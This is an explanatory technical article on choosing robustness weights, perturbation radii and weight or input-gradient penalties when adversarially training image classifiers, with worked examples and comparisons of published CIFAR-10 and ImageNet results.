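# Choosing the weights of robustness terms and norm penalties when training adversarially robust classifiers

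## What terms are added to the classification loss, and what does each coefficient control?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "frog" to a photograph. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A classifier with a very low loss on ordinary inputs can still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. Adversarial training methods address this by including a worst-case term in the loss, which measures how badly the model does under the most damaging change an attacker could make. The perturbation radius, ε, limits the size of that change, and the worst-case term may be multiplied by a robustness weight, β. Most training programs also add a penalty on the size of the model's weights, multiplied by a norm penalty coefficient,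 λ.

### Adversarial examples and the search for the worst input

An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies even though it differs very little from one the model classifies correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attacker can make one with little computation. Its fast gradient sign method computes how the loss changes with each input value, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a single step with ε = 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

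By convention, researchers define a small change by stating a threat model, the set of changes the attacker may make. The most common one limits the maximum norm of the change, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no input value moves by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the usual radius ε is 8/255. A CIFAR-10 picture of a frog has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. At this radius the attacker may shift each number by up to 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A person still sees a frog, but the attacker can shift all 3,072 numbers at once, and the effects on the model's output can add up.

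Finding the most damaging change exactly is out of reach for a large network, so training relies on an approximate search. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + a\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, $a$ is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the allowed set if a step leaves it. The expression $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ is the classification loss of a model with weights θ on input $x$ with label $y$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network on inputs altered by seven such steps, each of size 2 on the 0–255 scale, with a radius of 8 and a random starting point. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step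 attack.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Those percentages measure two different things. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the radius. Since nobody can try every change, researchers run an attack and count the inputs that survive it. This count can only err on the high side, because the attack may have missed a change that works. Certified accuracy errs on the low side. It counts only inputs for which a proof covers every allowed change, and the proof can fail for an input that is in fact safe. For any one model and radius, then:

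certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a given attack ≤ clean accuracy

How much accuracy under attack overestimates true robust accuracy depends on the attack, and PGD alone can overestimate it by a wide margin. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 does not change the predicted class, but it pushes that class's probability so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although successful perturbations may still exist, which is a form of gradient masking. On one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found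 that almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero, and that dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested over 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 models. Sound models also have lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured 56.60% for one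 network under ten-step PGD and 52.19% under AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy is more misleading when it is measured with a weaker attack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained with a single-step attack whose accuracy falls to nearly 0% under PGD, while their accuracy under the single-step attack rises above their clean accuracy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that seven of nine defenses from one leading conference depended on a form of gradient masking. AutoAttack is not definitive either. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists each model's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack accuracy. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack and radius are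 reported with it.

### The general objective

With these pieces in place, most of the training methods in use fit one formula:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}R(x_i,\delta_i,y_i;\theta)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2$$

- $n$ is the number of training examples, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and the correct label of example $i$.
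- $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes.
- $\ell$ is the classification loss.
- $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to input $i$.
- $R$ is the harm that the change does. Methods differ in how they measure it.
- $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights.

β works as a price. At β = 6 the optimizer will accept up to six units of extra classification loss to remove one unit of worst-case harm. λ is a price too, paid on the size of the weights. In plain gradient descent the penalty's gradient is λθ, so each step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate, before the data have any say. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, two common settings, that is a shrinkage of 0.005% per step. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so in batches of 128 an epoch (one pass through the data) takes 391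 steps, and the shrinkage comes to about 2% per epoch. ε is a different sort of quantity from β and λ: it changes what the model must withstand, and leaves the price of failing alone.

The effect of λ also depends on β. Raising β makes the data-dependent part of the objective larger, so the same λ has less relative influence.

### Three ways to use the worst-case loss

The oldest design is a weighted mixture. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized α times the clean loss plus (1 − α) times the loss on adversarial inputs. Their first guess, α = 0.5, worked well enough that they didn't try other values. Dividing the mixture by α puts it in the general form with β = (1 − α)/α, which is 1 at α = 0.5. If the objective also includes a weight penalty with coefficient λ, the division changes that coefficient to λ/α, so at α = 0.5 the penalty's weight relative to the clean loss is 2λ.

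Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean loss and trained on the adversarial loss alone:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the data. This is PGD adversarial training, and Teymourian and colleagues still wrote the objective this way in 2026. It has no β because it has only one data term, with nothing to weigh it against. Clean inputs still count, since δ = 0 is among the allowed changes and the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss. One can also split the worst-case loss into the clean loss plus the increase that the attacker causes, which is the general objective with β fixed at 1. What remains adjustable is ε. At ε = 0 the method is ordinary training, and as ε grows the attacker's share of the loss grows with it.

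The remaining design keeps the clean loss and adds a separate robustness term with its own weight. The best-known example is TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its extra term compares the model's predictions on the clean and altered inputs, without using the label. Some methods instead penalize the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with a coefficient μ, which avoids searching for a worst-case input.

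Zhang and colleagues compared the three designs on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and a twenty-step PGD attack:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of clean and adversarial loss | 85.25% | 45.89% |
| Adversarial loss alone | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Much of the almost ten-point lead of TRADES at β = 6 over the adversarial loss alone comes from differences in other training settings. Pang and colleagues retrained both methods with the same architecture, radius and weight decay. Under AutoAttack, TRADES reached 53.83% accuracy and the adversarial loss alone reached 52.19%, with clean accuracies of 84.04% and 86.07% respectively.

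### Why coefficients from different papers do not match

The symbol λ means different things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues write the robustness weight in TRADES as 1/λ, so a smaller λ puts more weight on robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, an early ImageNet study, uses λ for the relative weight of an adversarial example in a batch. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Tack, Yu and colleagues, 2021), λ multiplies a term that makes predictions agree across two altered copies of an image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) restates TRADES with β as the weight on the robustness term and uses λ for the balance between two sets of training data.

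Differences in scale cause errors that are harder to notice. Some programs penalize λ‖θ‖² without the factor ½, which doubles the shrinkage for the same λ. Some sum the loss over a batch, while others average it. Suppose a program sums over 128 images, reports a TRADES coefficient of λ = 1/6, and adds 0.032 × ‖θ‖² to the total. Dividing the whole objective by 128 turns the sum into an average and the penalty into 0.00025 × ‖θ‖². Setting 0.00025 equal to λ/2 gives λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the general formula, and β is 6. The reported 0.032 is 64 times this λ, but the same weights minimize both versions of the objective. The learning rate also needs converting, because the summed gradient is 128 times larger. β stays at 6 only because the program sums both data terms. If it summed the robustness term and averaged the classification loss, the effective β would be 768.

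β also depends on how many images in each batch are adversarial. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) uses batches of *m* images, of which *k* are adversarial, and gives each adversarial image a weight of 0.3. In the general form, β is 0.3*k*/(*m* − *k*). For a batch of 32, β is 0.3 with 16 adversarial images and 0.9 with 24.

Radii need the same care, though the most common mismatch is harmless. Zhang and colleagues used 0.031, which is 7.9 steps on the 0–255 scale rather than 8. When Pang and colleagues trained TRADES at both values, AutoAttack accuracy differed by less than one point between matching runs, and neither radius was consistently better. However, β = 1 in a mixture cannot be converted to β = 1 in TRADES, because the two coefficients multiply different quantities.

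### Four outcomes that people call failure to converge

*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) reports that an ImageNet network trained with an added robustness term converged only after the weight penalty was reduced from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Such reports are common, and "did not converge" can refer to four different events.

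Divergence means that the loss or the weights grow without limit, usually because the steps are too large. The weight penalty can cause this on its own, but only when its coefficient λ is unreasonably large. The penalty multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step, so they grow when ηλ exceeds 2. At a learning rate η of 0.1, that requires λ above 20.

Goodfellow and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the first layer's weights when training on MNIST. Even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large. Training got stuck on a plateau, where the loss stops falling although better weights exist, and error on the training set stayed above 5%.

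With continued oscillation, the weights stay within bounds but never settle. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the cause with a model that has a single weight θ, a single input *x* = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θ*x*)). If the attacker may move *x* by 1.2, the worst input is 2.2 when θ is positive and −0.2 when θ is negative. The slope of the worst-case loss therefore jumps from −0.1 to 1.1 as θ passes zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight just above zero drops by about 0.11, then rises by about 0.01 per step until it passes zero and drops again.

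A smaller learning rate would stop the oscillation but lead to the last outcome, convergence to a useless model. That worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the output is the same for every input. The problem is then the objective, since the optimizer has minimized it correctly. With a radius of 0.6, the slope is positive on both sides of zero, and the weight moves away from zero to a value that classifies the input correctly. Real networks can also become constant classifiers. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD always predicted one class, though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

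A plateau and a useless minimum can look identical on a training curve. In both cases, the loss can stay near ln 10, about 2.30, which is the cross-entropy of a ten-class model that gives each class a probability of 10%. One way to tell them apart is to compute the full objective, with the original β, ε and λ, using the weights of another model, such as one trained at a smaller radius. If the result is lower, a better solution exists and the optimizer did not find it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, because untried weights might still do better.

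## When does training on worst-case inputs amount to a norm penalty?

The worst-case loss of a linear classifier has an exact formula that contains a norm of the weights, so training against an attacker needs no search like PGD. For a neural network, a similar formula holds approximately at small radii, with a norm of the input gradient in place of the norm of the weights. Input-gradient penalties are derived from this approximation, so they approximate worst-case training only at small radii.

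### The exact result for a linear classifier

Take a classifier for two classes, labeled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, that computes the score *w*·*x* + *b* and predicts its sign. The margin *m* = *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) is positive when the prediction is correct. Cross-entropy for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−*m*)), which falls as the margin rises. The attacker therefore wants the allowed change δ that lowers the margin most, and the result is

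$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\big(w^\top(x+\delta)+b\big)=m-\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}w^\top\delta$$

Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm. If the attacker's limit is in the maximum norm, the attacker can move every input value by up to ε independently, so they move each one against the sign of its weight. The damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the limit is in the Euclidean norm, the dual norm is also Euclidean. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker does the most damage by changing only the input value with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

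Suppose *w* = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm. For an example with *y* = 1, the worst change is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. This reduction does not depend on the input *x*, so every example's margin falls by 0.35. With the same ε in the Euclidean norm, the margin would fall by 0.23.

No allowed change can flip a prediction if *m* is larger than ε‖*w*‖\*. The ratio *m*/‖*w*‖\* is therefore the distance to the decision boundary, measured in the attacker's norm. With a margin of 1 and a dual norm of 3.5, the distance is 0.286. If all the weights and the bias are ten times larger, the margin is 10, the dual norm is 35 and the distance is still 0.286. Shrinking the weights and bias by the same factor doesn't affect robustness either.

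A norm penalty can still help, because it changes which boundary the training finds. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) explains how for the Euclidean norm. The margin equals ‖*w*‖₂ times the signed distance *d* from the boundary, and an attack replaces *d* with *d* − ε. Adversarial training thus shifts all the examples toward the boundary or past it, while a weight penalty leaves them in place and stretches the loss curve. When the weights are small, the loss is almost a straight line across the data, so examples far on the correct side influence the boundary nearly as much as misclassified ones.

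### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

With a maximum-norm attacker, the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−(*m* − ε‖*w*‖₁))), where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An ordinary penalty adds λ‖*w*‖₁ after the loss has been computed. With the weights above and ε = λ = 0.1, both involve the quantity 0.35, but they charge it differently:

| Clean margin | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Increase from the attack | Increase from the outside penalty |
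|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 3.384 | 0.336 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.883 | 0.190 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.420 | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.35 |

The inside and outside penalties are almost equal for a badly misclassified example, but the inside penalty nearly vanishes when the model is confidently correct. For each example, the inside penalty affects the weights like an outside penalty whose coefficient is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong class on the attacked input. This coefficient is 0.097 at a margin of −3, 0.034 at 1 and 0.001 at 5. Its average over the training set is large early in training and falls as the model improves.

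Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this fading could be an advantage of adversarial training. Galloway and colleagues object that the penalty fades only when the model is confidently correct on attacked inputs, which requires a small ε. They trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s with ε = 0.25, using the fast gradient sign method, which finds the exact worst case for a linear model. For most of training, the loss stayed in its nearly linear region, where the penalty has its full strength. Given enough steps, training always reached the same solution, with about 96% clean accuracy and 71% accuracy under attack, regardless of the starting weights or whether a Euclidean penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 was added. Since 29% of the test inputs still failed under attack, the average probability of the wrong class could not have been close to zero, so the penalty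 could not have disappeared. Goodfellow and colleagues would be right if ε were small enough for the model to classify nearly all attacked inputs confidently and correctly.

The formula supports only a weaker version of Galloway and colleagues' warning that a large inside penalty could lead the model to favor wrong predictions. Weights of zero give every example a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and any attacked example on the wrong side has a higher loss. A model that gets all the attacked examples wrong therefore cannot be the minimum, though past a certain radius the best weights are exactly zero. Galloway and colleagues also report that training failed at ε = 0.5, but no classifier could have succeeded there, because a maximum-norm attacker with that radius can turn every image with pixel values between 0 and 1 into the same uniform gray.

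A norm penalty added outside the loss can reach similar robustness on this task. With a coefficient of 3.25 on the sum of absolute weights, the classifier had about 96% clean accuracy and 57% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.25. The same coefficient on the Euclidean penalty gave about the same clean accuracy but only 36% accuracy under attack. Raising the coefficient on the sum of absolute weights to 32 increased accuracy under attack to 75%, which is higher than with adversarial training.

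This robustness did not carry over to other attacks. Both adversarial training and a strong penalty on the absolute weights left a few pixels with large weights, and Galloway and colleagues could reduce the accuracy of such models to chance by setting a small number of those pixels to 1. The sum of absolute weights is the dual norm for attacks that change every pixel slightly, so keeping it small limits the damage they can do. For attacks that change a few pixels a lot, the limit depends on the largest weight, and the penalty does little to control how the total is divided among the weights.

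### Choosing the norm and its strength in linear models

Weight decay penalizes the squared Euclidean norm, which can be a poor measure of how far a maximum-norm attacker can lower the margin. Suppose two linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images each have a Euclidean norm of 1, so their weight decay penalties are equal. The first has a single nonzero weight, and its absolute weights sum to 1. The second spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 input values, and its absolute weights sum to 55.4. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the margin of the first by 0.03 and the margin of the second by 1.74.

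Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, asked which norm penalty is best to add when training already uses worst-case inputs. They studied linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, with labels from a hidden linear rule that may include noise. They calculated the test errors exactly in the limit where the number of examples and the number of input dimensions grow in a fixed ratio. They split robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs classified correctly when clean but wrongly under attack. Clean error depends only on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. At a given angle, boundary error grows with ε‖*w*‖\*/‖*w*‖₂, a ratio that stays the same if all the weights shrink by the same factor.

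Vilucchio and colleagues report that penalizing the dual of the attacker's norm significantly improved both accuracy and robustness compared with penalizing other norms. When data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the attack radius grows. For a maximum-norm attacker, this favors penalizing the sum of absolute weights over weight decay. The result helps choose the kind of penalty but not the value of λ, and its assumptions differ greatly from the conditions of image classification with a deep network.

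In linear regression the penalty works a little differently. If the prediction misses the target by *r*, the worst-case squared error is

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

With the weights used earlier, a point with an error of 1 contributes 1.35² = 1.82 to the loss. A perfectly fitted point still contributes 0.35² = 0.12, so the penalty never disappears while any weight is nonzero. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, credit Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) with observing that maximum-norm adversarial training can give sparse solutions in linear regression, with some weights exactly zero. So can the lasso, a standard statistical method that adds the sum of absolute weights to the squared error. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 increases this penalty as much as moving it from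 1 to 1.01, so a weight that barely improves the fit stays at zero. A squared penalty hardly increases when a weight first moves away from zero.

Xie and Huo worked out how the radius ε should change with the number of training examples, *n*, for linear and logistic regression and related models with a fixed number of inputs. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so that four times as much data halves it, weights whose true value is zero have a positive probability of being estimated as exactly zero. If ε shrinks faster, the attack has no effect on the estimates in the limit. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias from the attack outweighs the random error, and the estimates approach the true values more slowly. The 1/√*n* rule suits a statistician who uses ε to estimate the weights well. Someone defending against an actual attacker has to take ε from the threat model, because the attacker's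 strength does not depend on *n*.

A norm penalty added outside the loss has an advantage when the radius is unknown. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) considers linearly separable data, where some linear classifier gets every training example right. It defines a maximally robust classifier as one that keeps every training example correct at the largest possible radius. Finding this classifier is equivalent to finding the weights with the smallest dual norm that give every example a margin of at least 1. The paper shows that a penalty on the dual norm leads to such a classifier as the penalty's coefficient λ approaches zero.

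On separable data, the weakest penalty gives the most robust classifier. A model can always reduce its classification loss on such data by scaling up its weights, and a very small λ lets them become very large. The total loss then comes almost entirely from the example with the smallest margin. For a given norm, training reduces the loss further by turning the boundary to increase this margin, and the smallest margin divided by the norm is exactly the radius that the classifier withstands. With a larger λ, the weights stop growing earlier, while other examples still affect where the boundary lies.

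Experiments on synthetic data agreed with the theory. Any sufficiently small λ produced the maximally robust classifier, whereas adversarial training found it only at the largest achievable radius, which Faghri and colleagues had to know or search for. Even for linear models, the result covers only robustness around the training examples, requires a perfect fit, and doesn't address accuracy on new data.

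The linear result also did not extend to TRADES on CIFAR-10. Faghri and colleagues fixed the training radius at its best value and varied β, the coefficient of the robustness term. Robustness fell as β shrank, the reverse of the linear pattern. They hypothesize that a small β might work with a large enough network and enough training. In practice, the linear result gives no reason to set β close to zero.

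### The approximation for neural networks

A neural network has no single weight vector for the attacker to exploit, but close to a given input its loss is roughly linear. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ, then plays the part of the weights:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)=\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\|_*+o(\varepsilon)$$

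The last term is an error that shrinks faster than ε as ε goes to zero. Xie and Huo prove the formula for averages over the data, provided that the loss is differentiable, its gradient is uniformly continuous and the average dual norm of the gradient is finite. For the linear classifier above, the gradient's dual norm is ‖*w*‖₁ times the probability of the wrong class on the clean input. The penalty in the approximation therefore also fades as that probability falls, which distinguishes a penalty inside the loss from one added outside it.

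The approximation is good only at small radii, as the linear classifier shows. At a margin of 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula predicts a loss increase of 0.094, and the true increase is 0.107. At a margin of 5 and ε = 1, it predicts 0.023, but the true increase is 0.195, about eight times as much. In the second case, the loss is almost flat at the clean input but steep closer to the boundary. A gradient near zero can therefore mean that the model is robust, or just that the loss becomes steep only some distance from the input.

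In a deep network the gradient can also change abruptly. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The continuity condition then fails. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, handle this with a quantity ω(ε), the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within the radius. For a loss whose sign shows whether the classification is correct, they prove that no attack within ε succeeds if

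$$\frac{\ell_0-\ell(x)-\omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_*}\ge\varepsilon$$

where ℓ₀ is the value at which the prediction becomes wrong. A small gradient is only one of three things this condition asks for. The loss must also be well below ℓ₀, and its surface must not bend upward much nearby. A model that moves all its outputs toward equal probabilities has small gradients, but it also closes the gap to ℓ₀, so it gains no robustness. A penalty on the gradient at the training inputs does not directly control ω(ε), and training can reduce the gradient there while the loss stays high a short distance away.

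### Lipschitz penalties

A stricter approach is to limit the gradient everywhere, including between the training inputs. The Lipschitz constant *L* of the loss is the largest dual norm of its gradient at any input. The loss can therefore rise by at most ε*L* within a radius ε, with no correction for curvature. For the linear classifier, the Lipschitz constant of the margin is ‖*w*‖₁ = 3.5, and this bound gives the exact distance to the boundary.

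For deep networks the bound is much looser. Finlay and Oberman estimated it for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models under maximum-norm attacks, and it allowed an error rate of 100% at every radius they tried. One steep region anywhere in the input space raises *L* for every image, even those far from it.

*L* is also hard to compute, so many methods constrain each layer's weight matrix and multiply the layers' norms to get an upper bound. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, point out that this product is exact only when the direction one layer amplifies most is also the one the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one layer multiplies two values by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 100. A penalty on each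 layer would push the weights of this harmless pair to shrink.

The effect of a weight penalty on the outputs also depends on the network's depth. Galloway and colleagues note that in a ReLU network without biases or normalization layers, multiplying the weights of all *l* layers by *c* multiplies the logits by *cˡ*. Shrinking the weights of a ten-layer network by 5% reduces its logits by about 40%. The Lipschitz constant of the logits also falls by about 40%, but the network makes the same predictions, and the same perturbations cause it to misclassify inputs.

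### Why the coefficient of an input-gradient penalty does not transfer

The approximation for neural networks leads to two common versions of the input-gradient penalty:

$$\ell+\mu\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*\qquad\text{and}\qquad \ell+\frac{\mu}{2}\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^2$$

The unsquared penalty corresponds to an attacker who can change the input by at most ε, and μ equals ε. Finlay and Oberman print this coefficient as 1/ε, but their own bound gives ε. They derive the squared penalty from an attacker who can make a change of any size *t* but has *t*²/(2μ) subtracted from the resulting increase in loss. That increase is about *t*‖∇ₓℓ‖\*, so the best size is μ‖∇ₓℓ‖\*, and the net gain is the squared penalty above.

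The squared penalty has no single equivalent radius, because it acts on each example like an unsquared penalty with a radius of μ times that example's gradient norm. To match a radius of 8/255, μ has to be 0.003 where the gradient norm is 10 and 0.31 where it is 0.1. The squared penalty is therefore strongest on the examples with the steepest loss and weakens as training flattens the loss.

The right coefficient also depends on the units of the input. If a program stores pixels as 0–255 instead of 0–1, the gradients are 255 times smaller. To have the same effect, the coefficient on an unsquared gradient norm must be 255 times larger, as must a radius, and the coefficient on a squared norm must be 65,025 times larger. Programs also differ in whether they include the factor ½, as they do for weight penalties.

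Training on either version requires the derivative of a derivative. Double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in the early 1990s, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then differentiates the norm of that gradient with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that this took slightly more than twice as long per batch as ordinary training, while their single-step adversarial training took closer to three times as long.

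Finlay and Oberman avoid the second derivative with a finite difference. They compute the input gradient once, turn it into a direction *d* of length 1, and then treat *d* as fixed. The squared slope in that direction is approximately

$$\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

where *h* is a small step, set to 0.01 in their experiments. An ordinary backward pass can differentiate this expression with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-10 networks it was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

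They argue that the finite difference also discourages curvature, because the loss at *x* + *hd* includes any upward bend over the step. But the step is only *h* = 0.01, while a maximum-norm attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, 174 times as far. The networks trained with the penalty did have a smaller ω(ε) in their measurements, but such a short step would not guarantee this.

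For maximum-norm attacks, they set *d* to the signs of the gradient divided by √*N*, where *N* is the number of input values. The slope in that direction is the sum of the absolute gradient values divided by √*N*. Unless the program multiplies the squared slope by *N*, the coefficient on the squared sum is 3,072 times smaller on CIFAR-10 than in the formula.

### What the sweeps found

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in various typefaces (notMNIST), using the squared Euclidean penalty with a range of coefficients. On SVHN, larger coefficients gave smaller input gradients and better accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, but the networks took longer to reach high clean accuracy. At the largest coefficients, accuracy was poor and about the same with and without the attack, as one would expect from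 a network whose output barely depends on its input.

Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty coefficient with the best validation accuracy on adversarial examples made for other models, among those that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy. The chosen models resisted such transferred examples well, and beat adversarial training at radii larger than the 0.3 used to train it, but they seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on the models themselves. Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty improves robustness at least as much as adversarial training, but they used a single-step attack for both adversarial training and their accuracy tests. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the penalty compares with PGD adversarial training.

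Finlay and Oberman made that comparison two years later. They tested 1,000 images per dataset with four attacks, including PGD and one that uses no gradients, and counted an image as robust only if all four failed. The next table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. The penalty is on the squared sum of absolute gradient values for CIFAR-10 and on the squared Euclidean norm of the gradient for ImageNet. An ImageNet prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five.

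| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, μ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, μ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 20.3 |
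| Penalty, μ = 0.1 | 92.3% | 29.4% | 2.5% | 32.6 |
| Penalty, μ = 1 | 89.7% | 47.2% | 4.1% | 33.9 |

On CIFAR-10, raising μ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised accuracy at the larger radius by 11.7 points. At 8/255, the best penalized model is 12.7 points behind the network trained at that radius. Finlay and Oberman describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training and put the gap at about five points, which is too generous at 8/255. PGD training at 2/255 also beat the penalty with μ = 1 on all three accuracies. The penalty's advantage is that training takes about half the time.

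On ImageNet, the penalty helped considerably at 2/255 and hardly at all at 8/255, which is consistent with the limits of the approximation. The mismatch of norms probably contributed, since the penalty used the Euclidean norm and the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values. Against Euclidean attacks, the average distance to the nearest adversarial image rose from 0.55 without the penalty to 1.14 at μ = 0.1 and 1.75 at μ = 1. AutoAttack, which did not exist in 2019, might lower the accuracies in the table further.

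The same experiments show how badly μ transfers between norms. On CIFAR-10, μ = 1 reduced clean accuracy by 4.7 points when applied to the squared sum of absolute values, and by 16 points, to 79.7%, when applied to the squared Euclidean norm. The √*N* factor implicit in *d* would explain why the Euclidean norm had the larger effect. The sum of absolute values is never smaller than the Euclidean norm, but after division by √*N* it is never larger.

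### A coefficient that rescales itself

One way around these problems of scale is to adjust the coefficient during training. Johnson and Rim did this in August 2026 with a penalty that doesn't use input gradients at all. For each ReLU layer, their method takes the change that the ReLUs make to the layer's values and carries it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives a shift in the logits. The penalty *R* is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction and its prediction after a random multiple of this shift, summed over the layers. At each step *k* the coefficient is

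$$\lambda_k=0.01\times\frac{\text{classification loss}}{R}$$

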